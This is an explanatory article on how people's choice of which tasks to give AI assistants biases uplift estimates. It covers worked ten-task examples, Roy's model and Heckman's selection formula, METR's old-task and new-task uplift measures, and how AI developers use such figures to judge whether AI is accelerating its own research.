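# Selection effects when researchers choose which tasks to give AI assistants

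## Why the choice of tasks matters when measuring AI assistance

Task selection is the non-random choice of which tasks people do with AI, or which tasks they enter into a study of AI's usefulness. It complicates most attempts to measure how much AI helps with research and engineering. People who have an AI assistant rarely use it for everything. They use it on the tasks where they expect it to help, for all or part of the work, and do the other tasks without it. The tasks done with AI are therefore an unrepresentative sample of their work, and a gain measured on those tasks may not hold for the others. Statisticians call this kind of distortion a selection effect.

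### Uplift and agent scores

One of the two common ways to measure how much AI can do for research is to watch people work with it. The result is an uplift, the factor by which AI assistance raises what a person gets done. An uplift of 2 in time means that the same tasks take half as long. An uplift is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks it covers and whether it measures time or value, because halving the time spent on unimportant tasks does not double the value of a week's work.

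The other way is to test an AI agent (a model that can run code and use tools over many steps) without human help. Evaluators choose the tasks in advance and record how often the agent succeeds. This success rate, or a similar measure, is called an agent score.

Agent scores usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that evaluators run on one model after another and score in a fixed way. SWE-bench, for instance, consists of real codebases with real bug reports, and a model passes if its code change fixes the bug and satisfies the project's own tests. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that SWE-bench scores rose from the low single digits to nearly 100% in two years. The essay also acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Measuring that speedup requires observing people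 at work.

In a randomised trial, chance decides who works with AI, or on which tasks, so that on average the groups differ only in their use of AI. A recent example is the pilot in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. METR randomly assigned participants to a newer Claude model, Fable 5, or an older one, Opus 4.6, and asked them all to spend eight hours of active work making the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. Participants with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the older model's users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, participants could not pick or avoid tasks according to how well they suited the AI. However, the result covers only one optimisation problem, and it compares two AI models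 rather than work with and without AI.

Trials are expensive, so researchers also use existing material, such as usage transcripts. A usage transcript records what a person asked for during a session and what the AI wrote and did in reply. Companies have enormous numbers of them, and METR has tried to estimate uplift from 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff. In a May report on a survey of AI use, METR (2026) described such observational evidence as plentiful and fairly cheap to collect, but typically subject to selection effects.

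### Ten tasks, worked through

Suppose a researcher has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI cuts two of them to 0.2 hours (twelve minutes) and saves no time on the other eight. How much does AI help?

| What somebody measures | Tasks counted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole list | 10 | 20 | 16.4 | 1.22× |
| A log of AI-assisted work | 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 10× |
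| A trial from which the researcher withheld the two best tasks | 8 | 16 | 16 | 1× (none) |

Across the whole list, the eight unaffected tasks still take 16 hours and the other two now take 0.4, so the total falls from 20 hours to 16.4, a speedup of 1.22 times. Better AI on the same two tasks would barely change this, because even if they took no time, the list would still take 16 hours, a speedup of 1.25 times. Computer scientists call this ceiling Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Anthropic reports reaching this limit when engineers began producing far more code with AI and human code review became the new bottleneck.

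Suppose an analyst has only the log, which contains two sessions on tasks that would have taken four hours without AI and took 0.4 with it. The analyst calculates a speedup of 10 times, which is correct for those two tasks, but the log has no record of the eight tasks the researcher did alone. Real logs have the same gap. When Anthropic surveyed its engineers and researchers, they reported using Claude in 60% of their work, so even a complete set of their transcripts would not cover the other 40%.

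The analyst could get from 10 back to 1.22 by knowing what share of the researcher's hours the two tasks took up *before* AI. That share is 20%, and 1 / (0.2/10 + 0.8) = 1.22. The analyst could easily use a timesheet kept after AI arrived instead, but it would understate the share, because the more time AI saves on a task, the less of the new timesheet that task takes up. It would show 0.4 hours of AI-assisted work out of 16.4, or 2.4%, and the same formula would then give a gain of 1.02, which is too low.

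The trial goes wrong for a different reason. Its organisers ask the researcher to submit tasks, and will then toss a coin for each one to decide whether AI is allowed. The researcher leaves out the two tasks that AI would finish in twelve minutes each, because each would have an even chance of taking two hours instead. These are withheld tasks, meaning tasks that a participant keeps out of a trial to avoid the risk of doing them without AI. The remaining eight take two hours each with or without AI, so the trial finds no gain. If the researcher had withheld only one of the two, the result would have been 18 hours without AI against 16.2 with it, a speedup of 1.11 times. If the researcher had submitted all ten, the results would have averaged out at the correct 1.22 over many repetitions of the trial.

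In one of METR's trials, 30% to 50% of the developers surveyed said they were withholding tasks of this sort (METR, 2026).

Randomisation made the tasks with AI comparable to the tasks without AI among those submitted, but it did not control which tasks the researcher submitted.

So task selection can push an estimate either way, depending on where in the study it happens. In the example, both errors come from the researcher's preference for doing those two tasks with AI, which puts them into the log and keeps them out of the trial. Logs will not always overstate the benefit of AI, nor will trials always understate it. If the organisers had looked for tasks that seemed suitable for AI, and had chosen the same two tasks plus two others, eight hours would have fallen to 4.4 and the trial would have reported a speedup of 1.82 times.

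The figure of 1.22 carries an assumption of its own, which is that the researcher goes on doing the same ten tasks in the same proportions. METR (2026), in a July note on researcher uplift, modelled what happens without it. In that model a researcher divides a fixed amount of time between coding and everything else, and AI multiplies the code produced per hour by $g$. If coding took a share $\beta$ of the researcher's time before AI, the uplift on total output is

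$$U = \left[\beta\, g^{\sigma-1} + (1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

where $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how well extra code can stand in for other kinds of output. Treat the two fast tasks as the coding, with $\beta = 0.2$ and $g = 10$. If extra code is no substitute at all for the rest of the work ($\sigma = 0$), the formula gives 1.22 again. As $\sigma$ approaches 1 it gives 1.58. METR does not know which value fits AI research and tried a range. The ten-task figure is thus the cautious end of the calculation, the one that applies when every task on the list has to get done regardless.

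### Gain on all tasks, on handed-over tasks, and from access

Much of the confusion over uplift figures comes from treating different quantities as one. To see how they differ, suppose we change the example so that each of the eight unsuitable tasks would take 2.5 hours instead of two if the researcher used AI, because its mistakes take time to find and undo.

The *gain on all tasks* is the average effect if AI were used on every task, including those where it is a poor fit. The ten tasks would then take 20.4 hours, for a gain of 0.98 times, which is a slight loss. The *gain on handed-over tasks* is the average effect on only the tasks that people chose to do with AI, which is still 10 times. The *gain from access* is the effect on a person's whole work of having AI available and being free to use it or not. A researcher who uses it only on the two good tasks again finishes in 16.4 hours,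 for a gain of 1.22 times.

In the original version of the example, AI did no harm on the other eight tasks, so the gain on all tasks happened to equal the gain from access.

Which of these gains matters depends on the question. The gain on all tasks matters to a manager who is considering ordering staff to use AI for everything, which would be a mistake in this example. The gain on handed-over tasks matters to a researcher who wants to know whether AI was worth using where they used it. The gain from access measures how much faster a laboratory moves because its staff have AI. It is the hardest to estimate from a record of AI use, because it depends on work that left no record.

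If people choose well when to use AI, they will gain more from having access to it than from using it on every task, since they can decline to use it where it hurts. Whether they choose well is an empirical question. Access can even slow people down. In a trial from early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where it let them use AI.

A study's instructions partly determine which of these it measures. A trial that *allows* AI on some tasks measures the gain from access on the tasks participants submitted. One that *required* AI would measure the gain on all tasks. An agent's score on the same list would measure something different. An agent that completed the two easy tasks on its own and failed the other eight would score 20%, but that score would not be enough to calculate how many hours the researcher saved.

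### What AI developers use the measurements for

For most employers, a wrong uplift figure means a bad purchasing decision. AI developers have more at stake because they rely partly on such figures to judge whether AI is speeding up its own development. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* ranks uplift at AI companies among the most relevant metrics for judging how close AI research is to full automation.

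Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons probably related to automation. In practice, Anthropic asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concluded that it had not. This conclusion was based partly on benchmark trends and staff experience with the model, and partly on unpublished internal measures. Those measures combine direct estimates of productivity with indicators of how much research output is AI-assisted, and are open to every problem in the ten-task example. Anthropic had also stopped relying on its older suite of automated research tasks, because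 the new model beat the top human thresholds on all but one of them.

Estimates of the speed-up from AI can differ widely. In a staff poll on an earlier model, the median respondent claimed about four times the output, while Redwood Research thought well-informed employees would put the speed-up of their labour nearer 1.5 times. Neither number measures the pace of progress, which also depends on computing power and other things besides labour. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, objected to how heavily the report relied on a different staff survey, citing its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

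By the autumn, the estimates had moved close to a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

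That doubling is a rate of improvement in models, which METR estimated from benchmark results, and no choice of tasks by Anthropic's staff directly affects it. To estimate how much of the doubling is due to AI, METR had evidence that included employee surveys and about 15 interviews. Its tentative answer was about 80%. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check that figure.

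White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee on 4 December that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. There is still disagreement over whether the threshold has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already passed its early warning threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's November decision not to apply the automated-research threshold to its newest model.

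## How researchers choose what to hand over, and what that does to an average

How much the tasks a person does with AI differ from the rest of their work depends on why they chose those tasks. Several recent studies have examined people's reasons.

### What people hand over and what they keep

The most detailed account from inside an AI developer is Anthropic's (2025). In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent. Respondents used Claude in about 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. They probably interpreted the phrase differently, since some may have counted only work that needs no checking and others work that needs a light check. Either way, handing over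 a task usually meant working on it with Claude.

The interviewees gave fairly consistent reasons for handing over tasks. They gave Claude tasks whose results they could check quickly, tasks that were well defined or separate from the rest of a project, and code whose quality did not matter much, such as throwaway research code. They also used it for simple problems in areas they did not know well. Tedium also influenced their choices. On average, respondents said they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. One engineer probably wouldn't use Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes. Another had a lot of knowledge about the team's code that Claude lacked, and found it quicker to do the work than to explain it.

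Staff kept high-level thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that depend on taste or on knowing the organisation. Design and planning also showed the smallest productivity gains in the survey. Even those gains may overstate the average for all staff, because the survey counted only people who already used Claude for that type of task. An engineer who had tried Claude for design and given up on it would not appear in the design figure.

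Respondents also estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. This included interactive dashboards, documentation, extra tests and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. These tasks complicate any estimate of time saved, because without AI nobody would have spent time on them.

These numbers have the usual problems of a staff survey. About half of the respondents answered a post in an internal channel, and the rest were recruited by direct message, with a 31% response rate, so people with strong feelings about Claude may be over-represented. The answers were not anonymous, and the respondents' employer sells Claude. The percentages are also old. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged.

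In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 users of coding agents when they chose to work without one (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). The most common answer, from 59%, was that they would be faster or find it easier alone, and 38% mentioned tasks on which guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than doing the work. Both reasons rest on a forecast of how much AI would help. But 51% said they worked alone when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, which has little to do with finishing sooner.

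Researchers tend to have AI carry out a project but choose what to study themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the text produced by its researchers' coding agents into phases of research and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. Plans are shorter than code, so measuring by volume understates how often researchers ask for help with planning. But *Atria Dawn* (Guo, Gui and colleagues, 2026) found much the same split by counting decisions instead. In 769 task records from 56 people building an AI model, AI proposed the option in 55.4% of decisions about methods but only 16.9% of decisions about goals or scope, and humans made the final choice of goals 93.4% of the time.

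In that project, 96.5% of tasks involved AI, so selection happened mainly within tasks, when researchers chose which parts to hand over. A gain measured on the parts the agents carried out would still come from a selected sample.

Academics draw similar lines. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists recruited with an offer of access to Anthropic's tools. Among those who used AI for research, 97% of coding-agent users and 77% of the others had it write code, but only a third of all AI users had ever used it to draft prose. Participants in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) let AI scan large sets of papers and extract the main points, but did the careful reading and critical evaluation themselves. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) suggests that PhD researchers hold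 back tasks they see as closely tied to a human scientific contribution. That is a judgement about legitimacy, which a researcher could make even knowing that AI would be faster.

People disagree about which tasks suit AI. The experienced developers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) used agents for straightforward and repetitive work but not for core business logic. A participant in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said a project set-up task suited AI best and that he did not trust AI to debug. At Anthropic, debugging was the most common daily use of Claude. Wu and colleagues measured how much independence developers give their agents across 11 activities. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. If the decision to hand over a task varies in the same way, an analyst cannot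 remove the selection effect by matching tasks on type, because some people give their debugging to AI and others do not.

### Roy's hunters and fishers

Economists have studied this kind of choice since 1951, when A. D. Roy published *Some Thoughts on the Distribution of Earnings*. Roy imagined a village where people live by hunting rabbits or catching trout. Rabbits are slow and stupid, so nearly everyone catches about the same number. Trout are hard to catch, and a skilled fisher catches far more than a clumsy one. Each villager chooses the work that earns more. A visitor who counted only the fishers' catch would overestimate what the average villager could earn by fishing, because most of the bad fishers hunt rabbits instead.

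With AI assistance, tasks take the place of the villagers. Each task has two possible durations, one with AI and one without, and the researcher chooses whichever option looks quicker. An analyst who looks only at AI-assisted tasks is like the visitor who looks only at the fishers.

James Heckman and several co-authors turned Roy's story into methods for real data. In 2006 Heckman, Sergio Urzua and Edward Vytlacil gave the name "essential heterogeneity" to cases where people benefit differently from something and act on what they know of their own benefit. The average benefit among those who choose it then differs from the average over everybody. The first average corresponds to the gain on handed-over tasks, and the second to the gain on all tasks. Pedro Carneiro, Heckman and Vytlacil found evidence of such sorting in 2011, when they estimated that Americans who were more likely to go to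 college, for reasons the data did not record, also gained more from it.

### The selection formula

Let $g$ be the natural logarithm of the ratio of a task's time without AI to its time with AI. A value of 0 means AI makes no difference, 0.69 means it halves the time, and −0.69 means it doubles the time. Suppose $g$ follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) across all of a person's tasks, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

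Nobody knows $g$ before doing the task. The person has only an impression of it, $p = g + e$, where the error $e$ is normal and independent of $g$, with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. They hand over the task if $p$ exceeds some threshold $c$. The average gain on handed-over tasks is then

$$E[g \mid p > c] = \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,\lambda(z)$$

with

$$z = \frac{c-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}, \qquad \lambda(z) = \frac{\phi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)}.$$

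Here $\mu$ is the gain on all tasks, and everything after the plus sign is the selection term. $\rho$ is the correlation between the person's impressions and the true gains.

The function $\lambda$ is the inverse Mills ratio, which is the height of the standard bell curve at the threshold, $\phi(z)$, divided by the share of the curve above the threshold. It equals the number of standard deviations by which the average of everything above the threshold exceeds the overall average. The ratio is 0.80 when half the tasks pass, and it rises to 1.53 when about one in six passes, because a stricter threshold leaves a more unusual group. When 96.5% pass, as in the Atria Dawn project, it is 0.08.

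Among handed-over tasks, the average impression lies $\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,\lambda(z)$ above the overall mean, by the definition of the ratio. Part of a good impression is luck, so for every unit by which an impression exceeds the mean, the true gain exceeds the mean by only $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2) = \rho^2$ on average. Multiplying the two gives $\rho\,\sigma\,\lambda(z)$, the amount by which the average true gain on handed-over tasks exceeds the overall mean.

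Heckman showed in 1979 that this term acts like a variable missing from a regression, and that an analyst can estimate it and add it. Doing so requires information about the tasks people did alone, which a log of AI use does not contain.

### A worked example

This example uses invented values, $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 0.7$, chosen for easy arithmetic. With these values, AI makes no difference to the typical task, and about two-thirds of tasks take between half and twice as long with AI as without it. If the threshold is 0, the person hands over every task that looks at all quicker with AI, which is half of them.

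With perfect judgement, $\rho = 1$ and the selection term is $0.7 \times 0.80 = 0.56$. Converting back from logarithms, $e^{0.56} = 1.75$. The typical gain on handed-over tasks is 1.75 times, even though AI imposed on every task would give a typical gain of exactly 1.0. ("Typical" here means the geometric mean, the average one gets by averaging logarithms and converting back.)

If the person's errors vary as much as the gains do, so that $\tau = 0.7$ as well, the correlation $\rho$ falls to 0.71, the selection term to 0.39 and the typical gain to 1.48 times. When judgement is this poor, AI slows down a quarter of the tasks the person hands over, yet the average still looks good.

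Self-reports give a rough idea of how poor real judgement is. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) found that about one in six AI-assisted tasks was taking workers longer than before. This suggests that mistakes in handing over tasks are common enough to matter, though it is not a clean test of the model. Some of those workers may have been doing more of the task, or doing it better, and people are not good at timing themselves.

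The table adds two other ways of choosing tasks and a second measure, the saving in total hours if all the tasks take equally long without AI.

| How the person chooses | Share handed over | Typical gain on handed-over tasks | Typical gain over all tasks | Gain in total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No choice, AI on every task | 100% | 1.00× | 1.00× | 0.78× |
| By coin toss | 50% | 1.00× | 1.00× | 0.88× |
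| Perfect judgement | 50% | 1.75× | 1.32× | 1.24× |
| Errors as variable as the gains | 50% | 1.48× | 1.22× | 1.12× |
| Perfect judgement, but only where AI at least doubles the speed | 16% | 2.91× | 1.18× | 1.11× |
| Overrates AI's speed on every task by a factor of two | 84% | 1.22× | 1.18× | 1.05× |

The two units differ because a doubling and a halving cancel out in a geometric mean but not in hours. If AI doubles the time a two-hour task takes, it adds two hours, but if it halves the time, it saves only one. Requiring AI on every task would therefore lengthen this person's work by 28%, even with a typical gain of 1.0.

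### Choice as a benefit

The person finished the handed-over tasks sooner, so at least part of the difference between 1.0 and 1.75 is a real speedup, not bias.

Part of the advantage remains when we count all the work, including tasks done without AI. With perfect judgement, half the tasks gain 0.56 on average (in logarithms) and the other half gain nothing, so the average over all tasks is 0.28, or 1.32 times. With errors, it is 1.22 times. (The match with the ten-task example is a coincidence.) In this example, using AI on every task would give no average benefit, so the entire gain from access comes from researchers being free to do some tasks without it. A manager who measured the gain from using AI on every task, found 1.0 and cancelled the subscriptions would lose that gain.

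The benefit of choosing also grows with $\sigma$. If AI sped up every task by the same amount, the selection term would be zero. The more uneven AI's abilities are, the more people gain by picking their tasks, and the less we can infer about the other tasks from the average on the picked ones.

The last two rows of the table matter most for interpreting a reported gain. A cautious person who hands over one task in six reports a typical gain of 2.9 times, while an enthusiast who hands over five in six reports 1.2 times. Both have a typical gain of 1.18 times over all their tasks. A high gain on handed-over tasks can therefore mean that AI is very useful, or only that the person seldom uses it. To tell which, readers need to know at least the share of work handed over.

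A link between heavier delegation and time savings is hard to interpret. Epoch AI found that workers reported saving time on 53% of tasks where AI did most or all of the work, against 37% where it only assisted. Delegating more may save more time, but workers may also delegate more when they are in a hurry or when the task suits AI. Epoch AI lists both as possible explanations.

### When people choose for other reasons

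Often people are not even trying to save time, although everything above assumes they are. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, found that some developers divide the work by personal preference, with no engineering reason. METR's July note on researcher uplift lists convenience, fun and company policy among the things that may determine how researchers spend their time. One Anthropic engineer sometimes worked without Claude, even on problems it was sure to solve, to keep their own skills up.

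The same formula covers this case. Let $p$ be a person's inclination to hand over a task, for whatever reason, and $\rho$ the correlation between that inclination and the true gain. Suppose that half the tasks are still handed over, and that tastes unrelated to the gain affect the decision as much as the errors do. Then $\rho$ falls to 0.58 and the typical gain on handed-over tasks falls to 1.38 times. If these tastes alone decide, $\rho$ is zero, the selection term vanishes, and the handed-over tasks are a fair sample. If a person instead tends to hand over tasks with smaller gains, with $\rho = -0.3$, the typical gain on those tasks is 0.85 times, and their log makes AI look worse than it is on the rest of their work.

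How much selection distorts the average depends on how strongly people's reasons for handing over a task correlate with the gain, so the objection does not show that selection is harmless. Tedium probably correlates with the gain quite well, since boring tasks are often repetitive and well defined, and interviewees trusted Claude with tasks of that kind. Someone who hands over whatever bores them may end up with much the same list as someone who tries to save time. Wanting to practise a skill, by contrast, may lead people to keep tasks that AI would do very well.

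Habit is easier to study by experiment. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 people in all, using simple tasks such as adding two numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you note. In one experiment, participants were randomly assigned to do two tasks either with a chatbot or alone. Everyone then did two more easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who had started with it used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Because the later tasks came from the same pool for everyone, the difference came from what people had just been doing, not from how well the tasks suited AI. Choosing for that reason lowers $\rho$.

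Participants nonetheless tended to explain that whichever way they worked was faster. In another of the experiments, Yu and colleagues asked one sample to predict how long tasks would take and had another complete them, randomly assigned to work with or without the chatbot. People expected the chatbot to save 55.7 seconds per task. It saved only 7.5 seconds, too little to distinguish from chance, and on the easier versions of the tasks it added ten seconds. The developers in METR's first trial also believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. When people generally overestimate AI's time savings, they hand over tasks more readily, as in the last row of the table. The added tasks include some that AI slows down, which reduces both the gain on handed-over tasks and the gain from access.

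Even so, when participants were free to choose, they used the chatbot on 57% of the harder versions and 38% of the easier ones. The chatbot slowed people down on the easier versions but saved a little time overall, so the savings came from the harder ones. Participants were roughly right about which tasks suited the chatbot better, but they misjudged when it was worth using.

These experiments were very different from research work. Every task took less than five minutes, the participants were a sample of US adults, and writing the prompt took longer than reading and using the reply. An engineer who doesn't use Claude for a ten-minute job has already learned to avoid spending that time. The results are good evidence that habit and overconfidence affect the choice, but they can't be used to estimate $\rho$ for a research laboratory.

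Saving effort is harder to dismiss as a reason to use AI, because AI may really reduce effort. Among people randomly assigned to use the chatbot or work alone, those who used it rated their mental effort at 1.74 on a seven-point scale, against 2.36 for those who worked alone. They saved almost no time. Choosing AI to make work easier could therefore be reasonable, even if it looks like a mistake when judged only by hours saved.

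When people chose for themselves whether to use the chatbot, however, the result reversed. On average, they rated the effort of tasks done with the chatbot at 2.11 and tasks done alone at 1.99. The most likely explanation is selection, since people used the chatbot more often on the harder versions. An analyst who saw only these two averages would conclude that AI makes work more tiring.

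## Tasks that are done only because AI made them cheap

People respond to AI by changing their list of tasks as well as by handing over tasks already on it. In the ten-task example, AI cut 20 hours of work to 16.4, which leaves the researcher enough time for another 18 of the twelve-minute tasks. The researcher would then do in 20 hours what would have taken 56 hours without AI, a speedup of 2.8 times, even though AI speeds up the original list by only 1.22 times. Whether output has risen by 1.22 times, 2.8 times or something in between depends on what the 18 extra tasks are worth.

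Task substitution means shifting time to work that AI has made quicker or easier, including work nobody would have done before. It can inflate an estimate even when the record is complete. A perfect log of those 20 hours, including work done without AI, would still give 2.8.

### METR's three measures

In a May 2026 note, METR distinguished three quantities that people tend to report simply as "uplift". In METR's terms, a person's *old tasks* are the mix of work they would do without AI, and their *new tasks* are the mix they choose once AI is available, whether or not they use AI for each one.

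- *Uplift on old tasks* is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- *Uplift on new tasks* is the same ratio for the new tasks.
- *Uplift in value* is the factor by which the worth of a person's output rises, after they have rearranged their work around AI.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, write the two time measures as

$$U_{\text{old}} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j}, \qquad U_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}$$

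where $t^0_j$ and $t^1_j$ are the hours that task $j$ takes without and with AI, and $x^0_j$ and $x^1_j$ are how many times the person does it before and after AI arrives. Under certain assumptions, uplift in value is at least as large as $U_{\text{old}}$ and no larger than $U_{\text{new}}$.

METR gives the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day, writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes) that take an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each type of work, so now produces four documents and eight pull requests. AI would cut the old day's work from eight hours to six, an uplift of 33%, while the new day's work would take twelve hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 50%.

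The gain in value lies between these two figures. With AI, the engineer could have kept the old mix of tasks and done a third more of everything. The engineer chose a different mix, which must have been at least as good, so value rose by at least 33% if a third more of everything is worth a third more. Before AI, the engineer could have worked in the new proportions but would have finished only two-thirds of the new output in eight hours. The engineer preferred four documents and four pull requests, so the old output was worth at least two-thirds of the new output, which means value rose by at most 50%.

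To get an exact figure, METR assumes that value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, which favors a balance between the two. Value then rises from 4 to 5.66, an increase of 41%.

The range widens quickly as AI improves. In METR's other example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes an hour either way. Under the same rule for value, the engineer goes from four documents and 0.8 pull requests a day to four of each. The uplift is 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks.

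Economists ran into the same problem when measuring inflation. A price index tracks the cost of a fixed basket of goods. A Laspeyres index uses the basket people bought before prices changed, and a Paasche index uses the one they bought afterwards. Shoppers switch away from goods that have become relatively expensive, so the old basket overstates the rise in their cost of living and the new basket understates it. METR traces its inequality to a 1924 paper by the economist A. A. Konüs, who compared both baskets with the cost of maintaining the same standard of living. In METR's version, the hours a task takes are its price and the working day is the budget. Uplift divides the old hours by the new ones, the reverse of a price index, so the old basket of tasks gives the smaller number.

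### Which half of the day?

Averaging the speedup over a workday with AI can overstate the speedup on the work people did before. Suppose someone works four hours a day at four times their old speed and four hours at their old speed. In those eight hours they do what would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, so the average speedup is 2.5 times. Now suppose AI speeds up half of the *original* day's work by four times. That half takes one hour instead of four and the other half still takes four, so the day shrinks from eight hours to five, a speedup of 1.6 times.

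Both people could truthfully report that half their work goes four times faster, but one means half of their current hours and the other means half of the work they used to do.

When the tasks stay the same, the two calculations agree, as long as each uses the hours from its own day. With AI, the sped-up half of the work takes one hour in five, so the average is again (1 × 4 + 4 × 1) / 5 = 1.6. The 2.5 figure is higher because that person has spent the freed time on more of the fast work. If they also started from an even split, they now do four times as much of it as before. Under METR's square-root rule, the gain in value would be 2.

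| Example | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value (square-root rule) | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests twice as fast | 1.33× | 1.41× | 1.50× |
| Half the day four times as fast | 1.60× | 2.00× | 2.50× |
| Pull requests five times as fast | 1.67× | 2.24× | 3.00× |

A survey that asks people only how much faster they have become leaves them to decide which tasks to consider. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's staff surveys may have been thinking of tasks they do only because of AI, which would raise their estimates.

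### When the order fails

The inequality depends on people knowing how much AI helps on each task and choosing the most valuable mix. If they are wrong about AI, the order can reverse. Suppose METR's first engineer mistakenly believes that AI speeds up documents too, and moves to six documents and four pull requests a day. The uplift on old tasks is still 33%. The new tasks would have taken ten hours without AI, so the uplift on them is only 25%. By the square-root rule, value rises by 22%, less than either time measure.

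Yu and colleagues showed with simple tasks that such mistakes are easy to find. METR mentions other reasons why people's choices may not reflect the most valuable mix of tasks today. People may be practising with AI in the hope that it will be useful later, and employers find it hard to reward people for productivity.

Workers may also do the same tasks in less time and take the difference as leisure on the job, as *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) describes. They are better off, but their output has not changed, so their employer receives no more value even though both time measures show a gain.

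The argument also assumes that a third more of every output is worth a third more. If returns diminish, and a third more work is worth only a tenth more, the value of output can rise by less than the uplift on old tasks. Cunningham and Whitfill offer a definition that avoids this problem by measuring how many more hours the person would need without AI to reach a given level of value. The answer may depend on the level. At the old level, uplift on old tasks remains a floor, and at the new level, uplift on new tasks remains a ceiling. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord criticised the assumptions about value. It also reports that METR's economists conceded these were simplifications but maintained that the main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

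### Cadillac tasks

METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it quick, and if it adds far less value than the time saved would suggest. The analogy comes from *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), which compares AI to a change that makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota, rather than one that makes all cars cheaper. Someone who would have bought a Toyota now gets a nicer car, but is not richer by the old price difference.

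Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps with Claude Code once the model Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Work that would once have taken months now took minutes. However, he had built essentially none when earlier tools had already made it much easier, which suggests that he never wanted the apps very much.

People's choices put limits on what a new task is worth to them. METR's survey report describes someone who spends four hours of a working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If the week has 40 hours and AI makes no difference to the rest, the same work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, an uplift of 3.9 times. But the person didn't build the website before they had AI, so they must think it is worth at least four hours of other work but less than 120. The uplift in value could therefore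 be anywhere from 1 to 3.9, and more data on the time saved would not narrow that range.

To narrow this range, one would need to know how much of the work people would do at each speed between working without AI and working with it. Cunningham illustrates why with a hypothetical invention that makes gold 99% cheaper. People spend almost nothing on gold today, so judged by their old spending, the invention is nearly worthless. But suppose they then spend 1% of their income on things made of gold. Those things would have cost their whole income at the old price, so judged by their new spending, they have become twice as rich. The real gain depends on whether they would have started buying when gold was 20% cheaper or only when it was nearly free.

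METR's staff produce a lot of code that Thomas Kwa, also of METR, describes as barely useful in his July note on researcher uplift. For example, they have built a tool to draw the dependencies between tasks in a project, and redone a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Kwa points out that such code must have some value if people choose sensibly. AI rarely makes writing it more than 25 times faster, so code that would take an hour to write by hand must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as an hour's worth of the ordinary hand-written code they could have produced instead.

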